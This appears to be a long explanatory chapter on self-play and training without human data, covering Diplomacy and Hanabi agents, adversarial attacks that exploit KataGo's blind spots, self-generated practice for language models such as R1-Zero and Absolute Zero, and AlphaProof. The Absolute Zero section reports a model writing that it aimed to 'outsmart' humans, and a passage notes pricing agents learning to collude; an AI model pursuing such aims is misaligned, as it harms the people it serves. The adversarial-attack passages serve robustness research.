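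The results were very different in the seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues played one copy of an agent against six copies of another. The players split each game's score, so seven equally good agents would average 14.3% each. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
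| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA had probably learned incompatible conventions, like the drivers from different runs, because each scored below 14.3% when it was alone. If one run were simply stronger, it would have scored above that. In Diplomacy an order to support an attack has no effect unless it exactly matches the attack, so two players who want to cooperate can fail because each expects the other to lead.

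In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues kept the program close to human conventions while it trained. They first trained a network to imitate human players, which gives each action a probability τ. The program then maximised

u − λ × D(π‖τ)

where u is the expected score, π is the program's own probabilities, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π is from τ. A large λ makes the program play like a person, and a small λ lets it pursue the score. The researchers' agent, Diplodocus, assumed that the other players had various values of λ and used a small one itself. It therefore planned for human-like opponents while playing better than they did.

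The table shows average scores in two tests. In one, the researchers drew the seven players at random from a collection of programs. In the other, each game had one program and six people, and nobody knew which player was the program.

| Agent | Use of human games | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not tested |
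| BRBot | Trained against a fixed imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty for straying, sometimes very small | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Larger penalty for straying | 28% | 27% |

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants. Of the 43 people and programs that played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA thirty-second. The margins of error are about four points, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus beats the best people. DORA scored close to average, so its conventions made it a mediocre player among people but didn't leave it helpless.

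Like the original AlphaGo, DNVI started from human games and then improved freely through self-play, but it drifted away from human play and lost most of the benefit of its human start. Diplodocus needed the human games throughout its training.

Self-play can work with more than two players. In 2019 it produced a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, but poker offers few opportunities to cooperate, and the rules forbid most of them.

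### Hanabi and negotiation

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints to help the team play its cards in the right order. Programs that learn the game by self-play invent private codes for these hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint about blue cards that tells the partner to play the leftmost card. The code works for partners who trained together but misleads everyone else.

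Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to get separately trained programs to coordinate without using human data. They illustrate the method with a game in which two partners who can't talk each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so partners who trained separately match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play randomly relabels the equivalent levers for one partner during training. Favoring any one of the nine then no longer helps the partners match, so every program learns to choose the tenth lever.

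In Hanabi, Other-Play relabels the colours. A standard self-play program scored about 24 with itself but under 3 with copies from other training runs. Other-Play raised the score between runs to about 15, and it averaged about 16 with human partners, compared with about 9 for self-play. But it works only when one convention stands out from the rest, so it couldn't determine which side of the road to drive on, and it wouldn't produce English. Playing with unfamiliar partners remains difficult, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) still uses Hanabi as a standard test.

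In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to negotiate in conversation over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each side valued the items differently, and neither scored anything without a deal, so both could gain from one. The agents first learned from 5,808 conversations between people, then practised against each other for points.

When both agents kept learning, their language drifted away from English. The points depended only on the final division of the items, so nothing in the reward favoured English. The argument from isolated villages predicts this drift, and here it happened to agents that had started with human language. The researchers then froze one agent as an imitator of people and let only the other improve. The improved agent beat the frozen one by about 7 points to 4, but against people it scored slightly less than they did. Some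 of the conversations in drifted language later appeared in the press, with one agent repeating "to me" over and over, and several news stories wrongly claimed that Facebook had shut the system down in alarm.

### Positions that self-play never visits

An unexploitable strategy exists in Go, but programs trained like AlphaZero don't find it. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary won 97% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations a move, and 72% when KataGo ran ten million, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware. Human amateurs easily beat the same adversary.

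The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Such rings probably seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, because strong players rarely make the moves that lead to them.

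KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions like these. The original adversary then lost all 50 of its games against one of the new networks. After more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of its games against a KataGo network with this defense at 4,096 simulations. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others by training new adversaries against each.

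| Repair | Win rate of new adversaries | KataGo-style program's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 network) | 91% | 512 |
| More such practice (May 2024 network) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| The same | 42% | 65,536 |
| A transformer, a different network design, trained by its own self-play | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Searching longer helps KataGo but doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a ring attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 simulations and 27% at 65,536. Because changing the network design didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself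 is the cause. An opponent that is equally strong and plays the same way gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions.

DORA has the same weakness in Diplomacy. It beat top players at the two-player version, but programs trained specifically to exploit it won 86% to 90% of their games. Both sets of experiments favour the attacker, which can train for as long as necessary against a frozen program. But a person needs only a short explanation to defend against the ring attack, while KataGo kept losing to variations of it after training on many examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues like AlphaStar's may produce programs that are harder to exploit, though they require more computation.

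### Business, war and politics

War between two states is the closest of these to a two-player zero-sum game, although both sides usually prefer a ceasefire to complete destruction, and both may depend on allies. Self-play could suit a simulated battle between two sides with fixed rules, if the simulator were accurate. The system might also need human demonstrations at the start, as AlphaStar did. An enemy who obtained a copy could search it for weaknesses. The most promising use may be to look for weaknesses in one's own plans, because finding one is useful even if the system misses others.

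In business, one company's gain often isn't another's loss. Zhang and colleagues describe the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects must each confess or lie. If only one confesses, that suspect serves one year and the other serves eight. If both confess, they serve seven years each, and if both lie, two. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so self-play on a single round leads both to confess, and nobody can exploit either of them. Two companies that keep undercutting each other are in a similar position.

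When the same companies meet repeatedly, they may learn to keep prices high rather than undercut each other. Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that simple learning programs in a simulated market did this without communicating. Self-play can therefore lead to a price war or to something like a cartel, and neither may be what the company or the public wants.

Politics resembles the version of Diplomacy in which players can talk. A party in coalition talks has to judge which promises others will believe and what their voters will accept. A system can't learn these facts about particular people by playing against copies of itself. A language model learns some of them in pre-training, and Diplodocus shows that human records can keep later practice close to how people behave. Such records are much smaller than the trillions of words used in pre-training, so a shortage of web text matters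 less here. But they go out of date as people change their behaviour, including in response to the system, so developers would have to keep collecting them.

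## Language models that set and solve their own problems

Several recent papers on language models have "zero" in their titles, and some compare their methods directly with AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned without any human games, but the language models in these papers had all been trained on trillions of tokens of text, nearly all of it written by people, before the experiments began. "Zero" refers only to the next stage, in which the models learned from reward. Some models still practised on problems written by people in this stage, while others wrote their own.

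### Practice without worked solutions

Developers often teach a base model to reason by training it to imitate worked solutions, many of them written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained without this step. Its researchers suspected that imitating people would stop the model from finding better ways to reason. They trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 directly with reinforcement learning on about 80,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, each with a known answer or a set of tests.

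Each training step used 32 problems and worked as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, reasoning at length before each final answer.
2. A program scores every answer. It compares a maths answer with the known one, or runs submitted code against the tests. It also gives a reward of equal weight for using the required format.
3. The training procedure calculates each answer's *advantage*, A = (r − mean) / std, where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards for that problem.
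4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one step can move the model.

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. Every answer gets the same format reward, so that reward doesn't affect the advantages. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

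During 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although this stage of training included no examples of either.

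The table compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model but trained conventionally, and with R1, the version DeepSeek developed for users.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths competition) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
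| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero did better than DeepSeek-V3 on tasks like those it had practised and far worse on ordinary requests. It followed instructions less well than the base model, which scored 58.6% on IFEval. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 on worked examples that people had helped edit and check, and with reward models trained on ranked answers. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, a mild version of the drift in Facebook's negotiating agents, because its reward didn't favour keeping to one language. DeepSeek corrected this by adding a reward for language consistency, which slightly reduced the model's performance.

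### What R1-Zero owed to people

R1-Zero's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this training enabled the model to produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may also have learned some reasoning from them. To check whether this explained the result, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. The gain was smaller than R1-Zero's, but it can't have come from copying OpenAI's reasoning models.

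The quality of the starting model mattered a great deal. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried the method on general models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores barely improved, and they started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on AIME through practice, but 72.6% when it instead imitated R1's answers. Imitating a stronger model thus worked better than practice for this smaller model, whereas in Go the self-taught network overtook the one trained on human games within a day.

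DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero's own technique, Monte Carlo tree search. It divided answers into parts and searched over the possible continuations, using a value model to judge them. It then trained the language model and the value model on the results and repeated the process. The search could improve answers when the value model was already good, but repeating the cycle didn't make the models steadily better. There were far too many possible continuations, and capping the number at each step left the search stuck on mediocre answers. A good value model was also hard to train. R1-Zero therefore learned only from the final result, like the noughts-and-crosses program.

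### Absolute Zero

R1-Zero still needed people to write its problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. One model takes two roles, a *proposer* that writes programming puzzles and a *solver* that attempts them. The checker is an ordinary Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code.

Each puzzle consists of a program p, an input i and the output o that p gives for i. The proposer writes p and i, and Python runs the program to find o, so the answer is correct even if the model could not work it out. Programs are rejected if they use certain risky components or if a second run gives a different output. The solver then has to work out whichever part is missing.

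In one example from the paper, the program replaces each number in a list according to a table (0→2, 1→3, 2→1, 3→0, 4→4) and adds up the results. It gives rise to three kinds of problem:

| Kind | What the solver sees | What it must find | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [1, 2, 3] | The output, 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and the output 4 | Any input that gives 4, such as [4] or [0, 0] | Runs the program on the solver's input |
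| Induction | Five inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that does the same | Runs it on the examples, including five that the solver hasn't seen |

The five visible examples for the induction problem are [0]→2, [1, 2, 3]→4, [4, 1]→7, [2, 1, 0]→6 and [3, 0, 2, 4]→7. If the solver guesses that the program replaces each number with another and adds up the results, it can work out every replacement. The first example shows that 0 becomes 2. The fourth then means that the values for 1 and 2 add up to 4, so by the second example 3 becomes 0. Combining that sum with the other two examples shows that 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1 and 4 stays 4.

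The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt each problem eight times and calculates the share s of successes:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

A problem gets no reward if the solver always or never solves it. A problem solved in one of eight attempts gets 0.875, and one solved in seven gets 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the solver can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours problems of moderate difficulty.

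The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the method could have started without it. They trained several models this way and tested them on standard benchmarks. In the table, the coding and maths columns are averages over several tests, and the last column is the average of those two columns.

| Model | Practice problems from people | Coding | Maths | Overall |
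|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before practice | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Same start, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Same start, Absolute Zero | None | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before practice | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Same start, AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Same start, Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero finished 1.8 points behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model of its size, when both had the same starting point. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat Open-Reasoner-Zero by 1.8 points, but those two models had different starting points. So puzzles that a model invents can be nearly as useful as tens of thousands of human ones, and for the coding model they were more useful than the 22,000 programming problems used to train AceCoder. The practice also carried over surprisingly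 well, since maths improved more than coding did even though all the puzzles were about code.

Training the proposer mattered less than the comparison with self-play suggests. When the researchers trained only the solver and prompted the model for new puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.4, a gain of 5.6 points compared with 7.0 for the full method. AlphaZero needed an opponent that kept improving, but here a model that could already write varied programs was able to propose useful puzzles without being trained to do so.

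The conference version of *Absolute Zero* specifies that its title excludes "any external human or distillation data". (Distillation means training on another model's answers.) This applies to the practice stage, which came after pre-training on human text, and the results showed signs of that earlier training. While designing a puzzle, one version based on Meta's Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues treat this as a safety concern. The Python interpreter rewarded only valid and suitably difficult puzzles, so the idea most likely came from the pre-training text.

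### Other ways to supply the reward

A Python interpreter is a nearly ideal checker, but most subjects have no equivalent. Related methods differ mainly in how they replace it. R-Zero, compared with J-Zero above, has no outside checker and treats the model's most common answer as correct. Its proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, so the reward is highest when exactly half agree.

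*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* describes a contest in which one copy of the model writes requests and another answers them. A learned reward model scores the answers, and the first copy is rewarded when the second scores badly. In SPIRAL (2025), Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues had a language model play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a bargaining game against itself, and the rules decided the winner. This is self-play in AlphaZero's sense, but the aim was to improve the model's general reasoning. In SPICE, which Bo Liu then worked on at Meta, the proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer the document contains, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document. Also at Meta, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues trained a model to put bugs into real software and then repair them, using the software's own tests to check the repairs.

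| Method | Starting model | What decides whether an answer is right | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python | 10.2 points, coding and maths |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B | The model's most common answer | 6.5 points, maths |
| Language Self-Play | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | A learned reward model | Better at instructions, maths and coding |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B | The rules of the game | 8.6% in maths after poker alone |
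| SPICE | Several, including Qwen3-4B | A human document | 8.9% in maths, 9.8% in general reasoning |
| Software repair | Meta's Code World Model, 32 billion parameters | The software's tests | 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified |

The gains come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they do show that several kinds of reward can improve a model after pre-training. Most of the models are small, however, and a ten-point gain is usually easier to get from a weak model than from a strong one. The poker result is the most striking because poker seems so different from the test. It probably worked because the game made the model practise calculating odds and considering cases one by one, both of which were covered in its pre-training data.

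### Why the gains level off

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, but language models that set their own problems have often stopped improving after a few rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that R-Zero usually levelled off or got worse after three rounds, falling back towards the scores of its starting model. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model's scores on tests that resembled its practice levelled off after about 200 steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models continued to improve. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may contribute.

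Wrong answers are the most obvious cause for R-Zero. If 45% of the model's answers to a question are the same wrong one and 40% are right, the vote picks the wrong one and training makes it more common. The vote can help only when the right answer is already the most common, which happens less often as the questions get harder. R-Zero reports that the share of correct answers in its training data fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Checking answers with Python avoids this kind of mistake, however hard the puzzle.

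The problems can also become too similar. According to *R-Diverse*, R-Zero's questions can look varied while all needing the same reasoning skills, and new questions can resemble those of earlier rounds. *R-Diverse* therefore compares questions by the skills the solver uses on them, and checks each new batch against earlier ones. The resulting system kept improving for five rounds, longer than R-Zero did but far shorter than training in Go.

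*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that R-Zero's questions stagnated early, and that the usual measures of variety failed to detect it. The suggested explanation is that language has no outside rules like those that decide a game of Go, so a proposer can earn its reward without writing a usefully difficult question. For example, "How many people fit in a car?" would score very well under R-Zero's formula if half of the solver's answers were four and half were five, but the question is vague rather than hard, and practising on it teaches nothing.

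Narrowing affects the solver as well. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports that the entropy of Absolute Zero's models fell during training. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a drop means its attempts are less varied and it has fewer new approaches to try. The proposer's entropy stayed higher than the solver's. Chae and colleagues also tested a reward that was highest when half of the attempts succeeded, as in R-Zero, and final accuracy dropped by 2%. Adjusting the difficulty alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

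SPICE points to another cause, that the proposer and solver are copies of the same model and know the same things. The proposer can set exercises but can't correct a false belief that they share. Documents give the proposer knowledge that the solver lacks, and they give each question an answer that doesn't depend on the model's own output. SPICE's model improved more with documents, and levelled off earlier without them. The repair model had a similar advantage, because it worked on real programs that came with tests. Throughout training, it stayed ahead of a model that practised on bug reports written by people.

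In both cases the outside information was something people had written, such as web pages, books or software, so the method relies on human data. It may still ease the data shortage considerably, because a page that a model has already read in pre-training can also supply practice problems.

Liu and colleagues argue that these systems are "not real self-play". The proposer and solver are not playing a zero-sum game, so training has no unbeatable strategy to approach. They see it as a model choosing its own course of study. They also found that how much a model could learn from Absolute Zero's three kinds of puzzle rose and fell from round to round. They think a model must become larger or use more computation as it learns, or it will have no room for anything new. This could explain the early halt of the 3-billion-parameter model, but so could several other things.

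### Whether practice adds abilities or makes them reliable

In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that reinforcement learning mostly helps language models do reliably what their base models could already do occasionally. Several of them also worked on *Absolute Zero*. They used *pass@k*, which measures how often at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The trained models beat their base models with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them.

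An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 96% |
| After practice | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is twenty times better with a single attempt. But practice has made its answers less varied, and it has lost the approach that occasionally solved problem B. If this happens generally, practice can't take a model beyond what it learned in pre-training, and a shortage of text would eventually limit both pre-training and practice.

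Chae and colleagues ran the same test on Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, with similar results. The trained models did better when given few attempts and the base models did better when given many, although the base models' lead was small enough to be due to chance. They concluded that practice can't make a model produce solutions that the base model couldn't. DeepSeek's researchers similarly describe their own success as unlocking potential that was already in the base model.

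Practice can lead a language model to solutions that its base model would never realistically find. It can do this in stages, because learning to solve easier problems also changes how the model approaches harder ones. In the strict sense, nothing lies outside what the base model could produce, since it gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small. The same is true of Go. AlphaZero's untrained network played at random, so it could have played a perfect game by chance, but nobody would say that it could already play Go. Yue's experiments show that particular training runs didn't get far, but they don't show that such training never can.

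Xumeng Wen and colleagues also questioned the test in 2025, pointing out that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and that many attempts give it many chances to do so. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. When Wen and colleagues counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models did better. Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, though, and Chae and colleagues' comparison included two of them.

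Researchers at Nvidia replied with ProRL (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more steps than usual and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. On some of these, the starting model failed every attempt, while the trained one succeeded. This is good evidence that practice can add abilities the starting model lacked, but that model had already learned to reason by imitating R1.

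Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test by inventing functions that change strings of text and could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They first taught a model what each function did, then rewarded it for working out the result of applying two in a row. The model learned to do this for new pairs, and also got better at longer chains that it had not been trained on. The ability to combine skills was new in any ordinary sense, but the model needed the separate skills first.

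Together these results suggest that practice can extend a model's abilities by combining what it already knows, and that short runs on one kind of problem mostly make it more reliable. The starting model probably still matters, as Pachocki's 2026 account of OpenAI's advances in mathematics suggests, because a base model with more facts and skills has more to combine through practice. We can't tell from this evidence how far practice could improve a model whose pre-training had stopped improving.

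The dispute matters less to someone who wants a useful model. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is of little use to a person who can't tell which attempt is right, but practice may make it succeed most of the time. This helps explain the large gain from GPT-4o to o3.

### Learning language without people

No system has learned general language ability without human text. Every model described here was first trained on a large amount of it, and their methods differ in a much smaller part of training.

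Some models have trained mostly on text that other models wrote. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained a small model called phi-1.5 mainly on textbook-style passages generated by a larger one, and it performed as well as models several times its size on some tests of reasoning. But the larger model had learned from people, so phi-1.5 still received human knowledge indirectly.

Programs can invent a way of communicating from scratch. In a 2017 experiment by Satwik Kottur and colleagues, one program could see an object and another had to find out its colour, shape or style by exchanging symbols with it. They quickly developed codes that worked almost perfectly, but people couldn't interpret the codes, which usually had no separate words for colours and shapes. The codes became more like a language, with symbols that combined to describe new objects, only after the researchers limited the vocabulary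 and took away one program's memory. Even then, the programs' symbol for "blue" had no connection with the English word, and they could have learned that connection only from people.

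## Mathematics, where a proof checker plays the part of the rules

The Python interpreter that checked Absolute Zero's puzzles can show that a program gives the right output only for the inputs tested. A mathematical proof covers every case, and a computer can check each step. This makes mathematics the closest to Go among the large fields of knowledge, and the best place to test whether AlphaZero's method works outside games.

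### How a proof becomes a game

Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s for verifying software. A user writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small piece of code called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from a few axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written the kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

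Formal proofs can use anything in Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, but writing them by hand is slow. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem, which concerns how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Volunteers with a few free hours at the weekend each took on one small piece.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². Lean treats this as a goal. The user types a *tactic*, a command that carries out a step of the proof. The induction tactic replaces the goal with two others:

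1. No odd numbers add up to 0².
2. If the first k odd numbers add up to k², then adding the next one, 2k + 1, gives (k + 1)².

A simplifying tactic proves goal 1. In goal 2, the user substitutes k² for the sum, leaving k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)², which an algebra tactic then proves. After these four tactics no goals remain, and the kernel accepts the proof.

| | Go | Proof in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The stones on the board | The remaining goals and the facts available for each |
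| Move | Placing a stone, or passing | A tactic |
| What follows from a move | The rules give the next position | Lean gives the new goals, or an error |
| End | Both players pass | No goals remain |
| Result | A count of the final board | The kernel accepts or rejects the proof |

The proof checker Lean provides exact rules and a result that is very hard to dispute. It also acts as a simulator in which a search program can undo a tactic and try another, as AlphaZero did with moves.

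### What Lean doesn't supply

The task in Go is always to win, but in mathematics someone has to decide what to prove and then state it in Lean, where mistakes are easy to make. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0. The statement that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers is therefore false in Lean, although the same rule is true in school algebra. Other mistakes make a hard problem trivial, and the kernel will then accept a valid proof of a different statement from the one intended.

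Theorem proving also has no opponent that improves with the learner. A theorem doesn't get harder during training, so harder problems have to come from another source.

Most attempts fail because the checker rejects a proof with a single gap just as it rejects nonsense. There is also no short list of moves to choose from, since a tactic is a piece of text and can contain any formula.

### AlphaProof

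DeepMind's AlphaProof addresses all of these problems and uses human data for nearly all of them. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pre-trained language model combined with the AlphaZero algorithm. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

AlphaProof's network takes the current goals and suggests tactics, as AlphaZero's policy suggested moves. It also estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so a shorter proof scores better, and a finished goal has a value of 0. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, describes what happens when a tactic splits a goal into several. The search passes back the value of the hardest part, which gives

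V(goal) = max over tactics of [−1 + min over the resulting goals of V]

In the odd-numbers example, goal 1 needs one tactic, so its value is −1, and goal 2 needs two, so its value is −2. The value before the induction step is −1 + min(−1, −2) = −3, although the whole proof uses four tactics. Taking the minimum makes sense because the proof fails if any goal is left unproved, so the search should focus on the goal where it is most likely to get stuck.

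The table separates what people wrote from what AlphaProof generated. The translation figures also appear in *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a student presentation by Boulay, Moulin and Chai.

| Stage | Written by people | Generated by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | Little or nothing |
| Learning to use tactics | About 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib | Nothing |
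| Preparing practice problems | About a million problems in ordinary language | About 80 million Lean statements |
| Main practice | Mathlib's definitions and theorems, which proofs can cite | Proofs and disproofs of millions of statements |
| Practice on one hard problem | The problem and its translation into Lean | Variants of the problem, and proofs of those |

A version of Google's Gemini translated the problems into formal statements, having learned how from people's translations and from pre-training. It produced many versions of each problem. Some were wrong, but this did little harm in practice because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement. AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, and could learn from either. A translation error therefore only gave it a different exercise, whereas errors by a learned judge train a model to make the same errors.

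Developers in other fields with a good checker also don't need to be careful about where practice problems come from, as long as they check the answers rigorously.

When its ordinary search couldn't solve a problem, AlphaProof generated variants, such as special cases and simpler versions, and trained on them in the same way until it could prove the original. These variants partly replaced the missing opponent by giving AlphaProof slightly easier problems to practise on, though someone still had to provide the original problem.

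AlphaProof's training therefore looks much more like the original AlphaGo's than AlphaZero's. No published version of AlphaProof began with random tactics, so nobody can repeat the comparison DeepMind made in Go between self-taught and human-taught networks.

### The 2024 Olympiad and AlphaGeometry

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, people translated the problems into Lean by hand before DeepMind's systems attempted them. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing DeepMind's score to 28 points, one below the threshold for a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

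Contestants have nine hours in total. DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, so the medal comparison favours them. However, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist who marked the solutions, said that one construction was well beyond what he had thought programs could do. When a problem asked for a value as well as a proof, other DeepMind systems working in ordinary language helped find the value, and AlphaProof then had to prove it was correct. According to Nature Asia (2025), Hubert and colleagues acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

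AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of AlphaGeometry 2, comes closer to doing without human examples. DeepMind's program drew random diagrams and used fixed rules of geometry to derive every fact it could about each. It then picked a fact and traced which points its derivation needed. Some of these points were needed only to prove the fact, not to state it, like the extra line a student draws to make a proof work. DeepMind produced about 100 million such theorems and trained a language model on them from scratch, mainly to teach it which extra points to add. In January 2024, DeepMind reported that the system had solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, about as many as an average gold medallist.

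AlphaGeometry was trained without human proofs, but people wrote its rules and chose the kinds of diagram it could draw. It also didn't learn by self-play, because the theorems it trained on came from a fixed procedure that didn't depend on how good the model was. The method worked because a short list of rules covers much of Olympiad geometry, but there is no comparable list for mathematics as a whole.

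The following year, the company Harmonic reached gold standard at the Olympiad with a system that used Lean, and ByteDance reached silver, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold, with language models that wrote their proofs in English. So systems no longer needed an exact checker to produce proofs at this level, although one may still have helped in training, and people had to read the English proofs to mark them.

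### The results of 2026

School competitions use problems that someone has already solved. In 2026, AI companies began to publish results on open questions.

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a decades-old result about the Riemann zeta function while trying, and failing, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the work, and a version written for the proof checker Lean passed a standard validation tool. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Lean played a major role in both projects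 and that OpenAI formulated its results fully in Lean.

Both groups worked on a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize description allows such a force, but many mathematicians also want to know what happens without one. Checking a proof doesn't help decide which version matters more, and it couldn't settle the dispute over credit. Buckmaster accused an OpenAI researcher of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, which the researcher called false.

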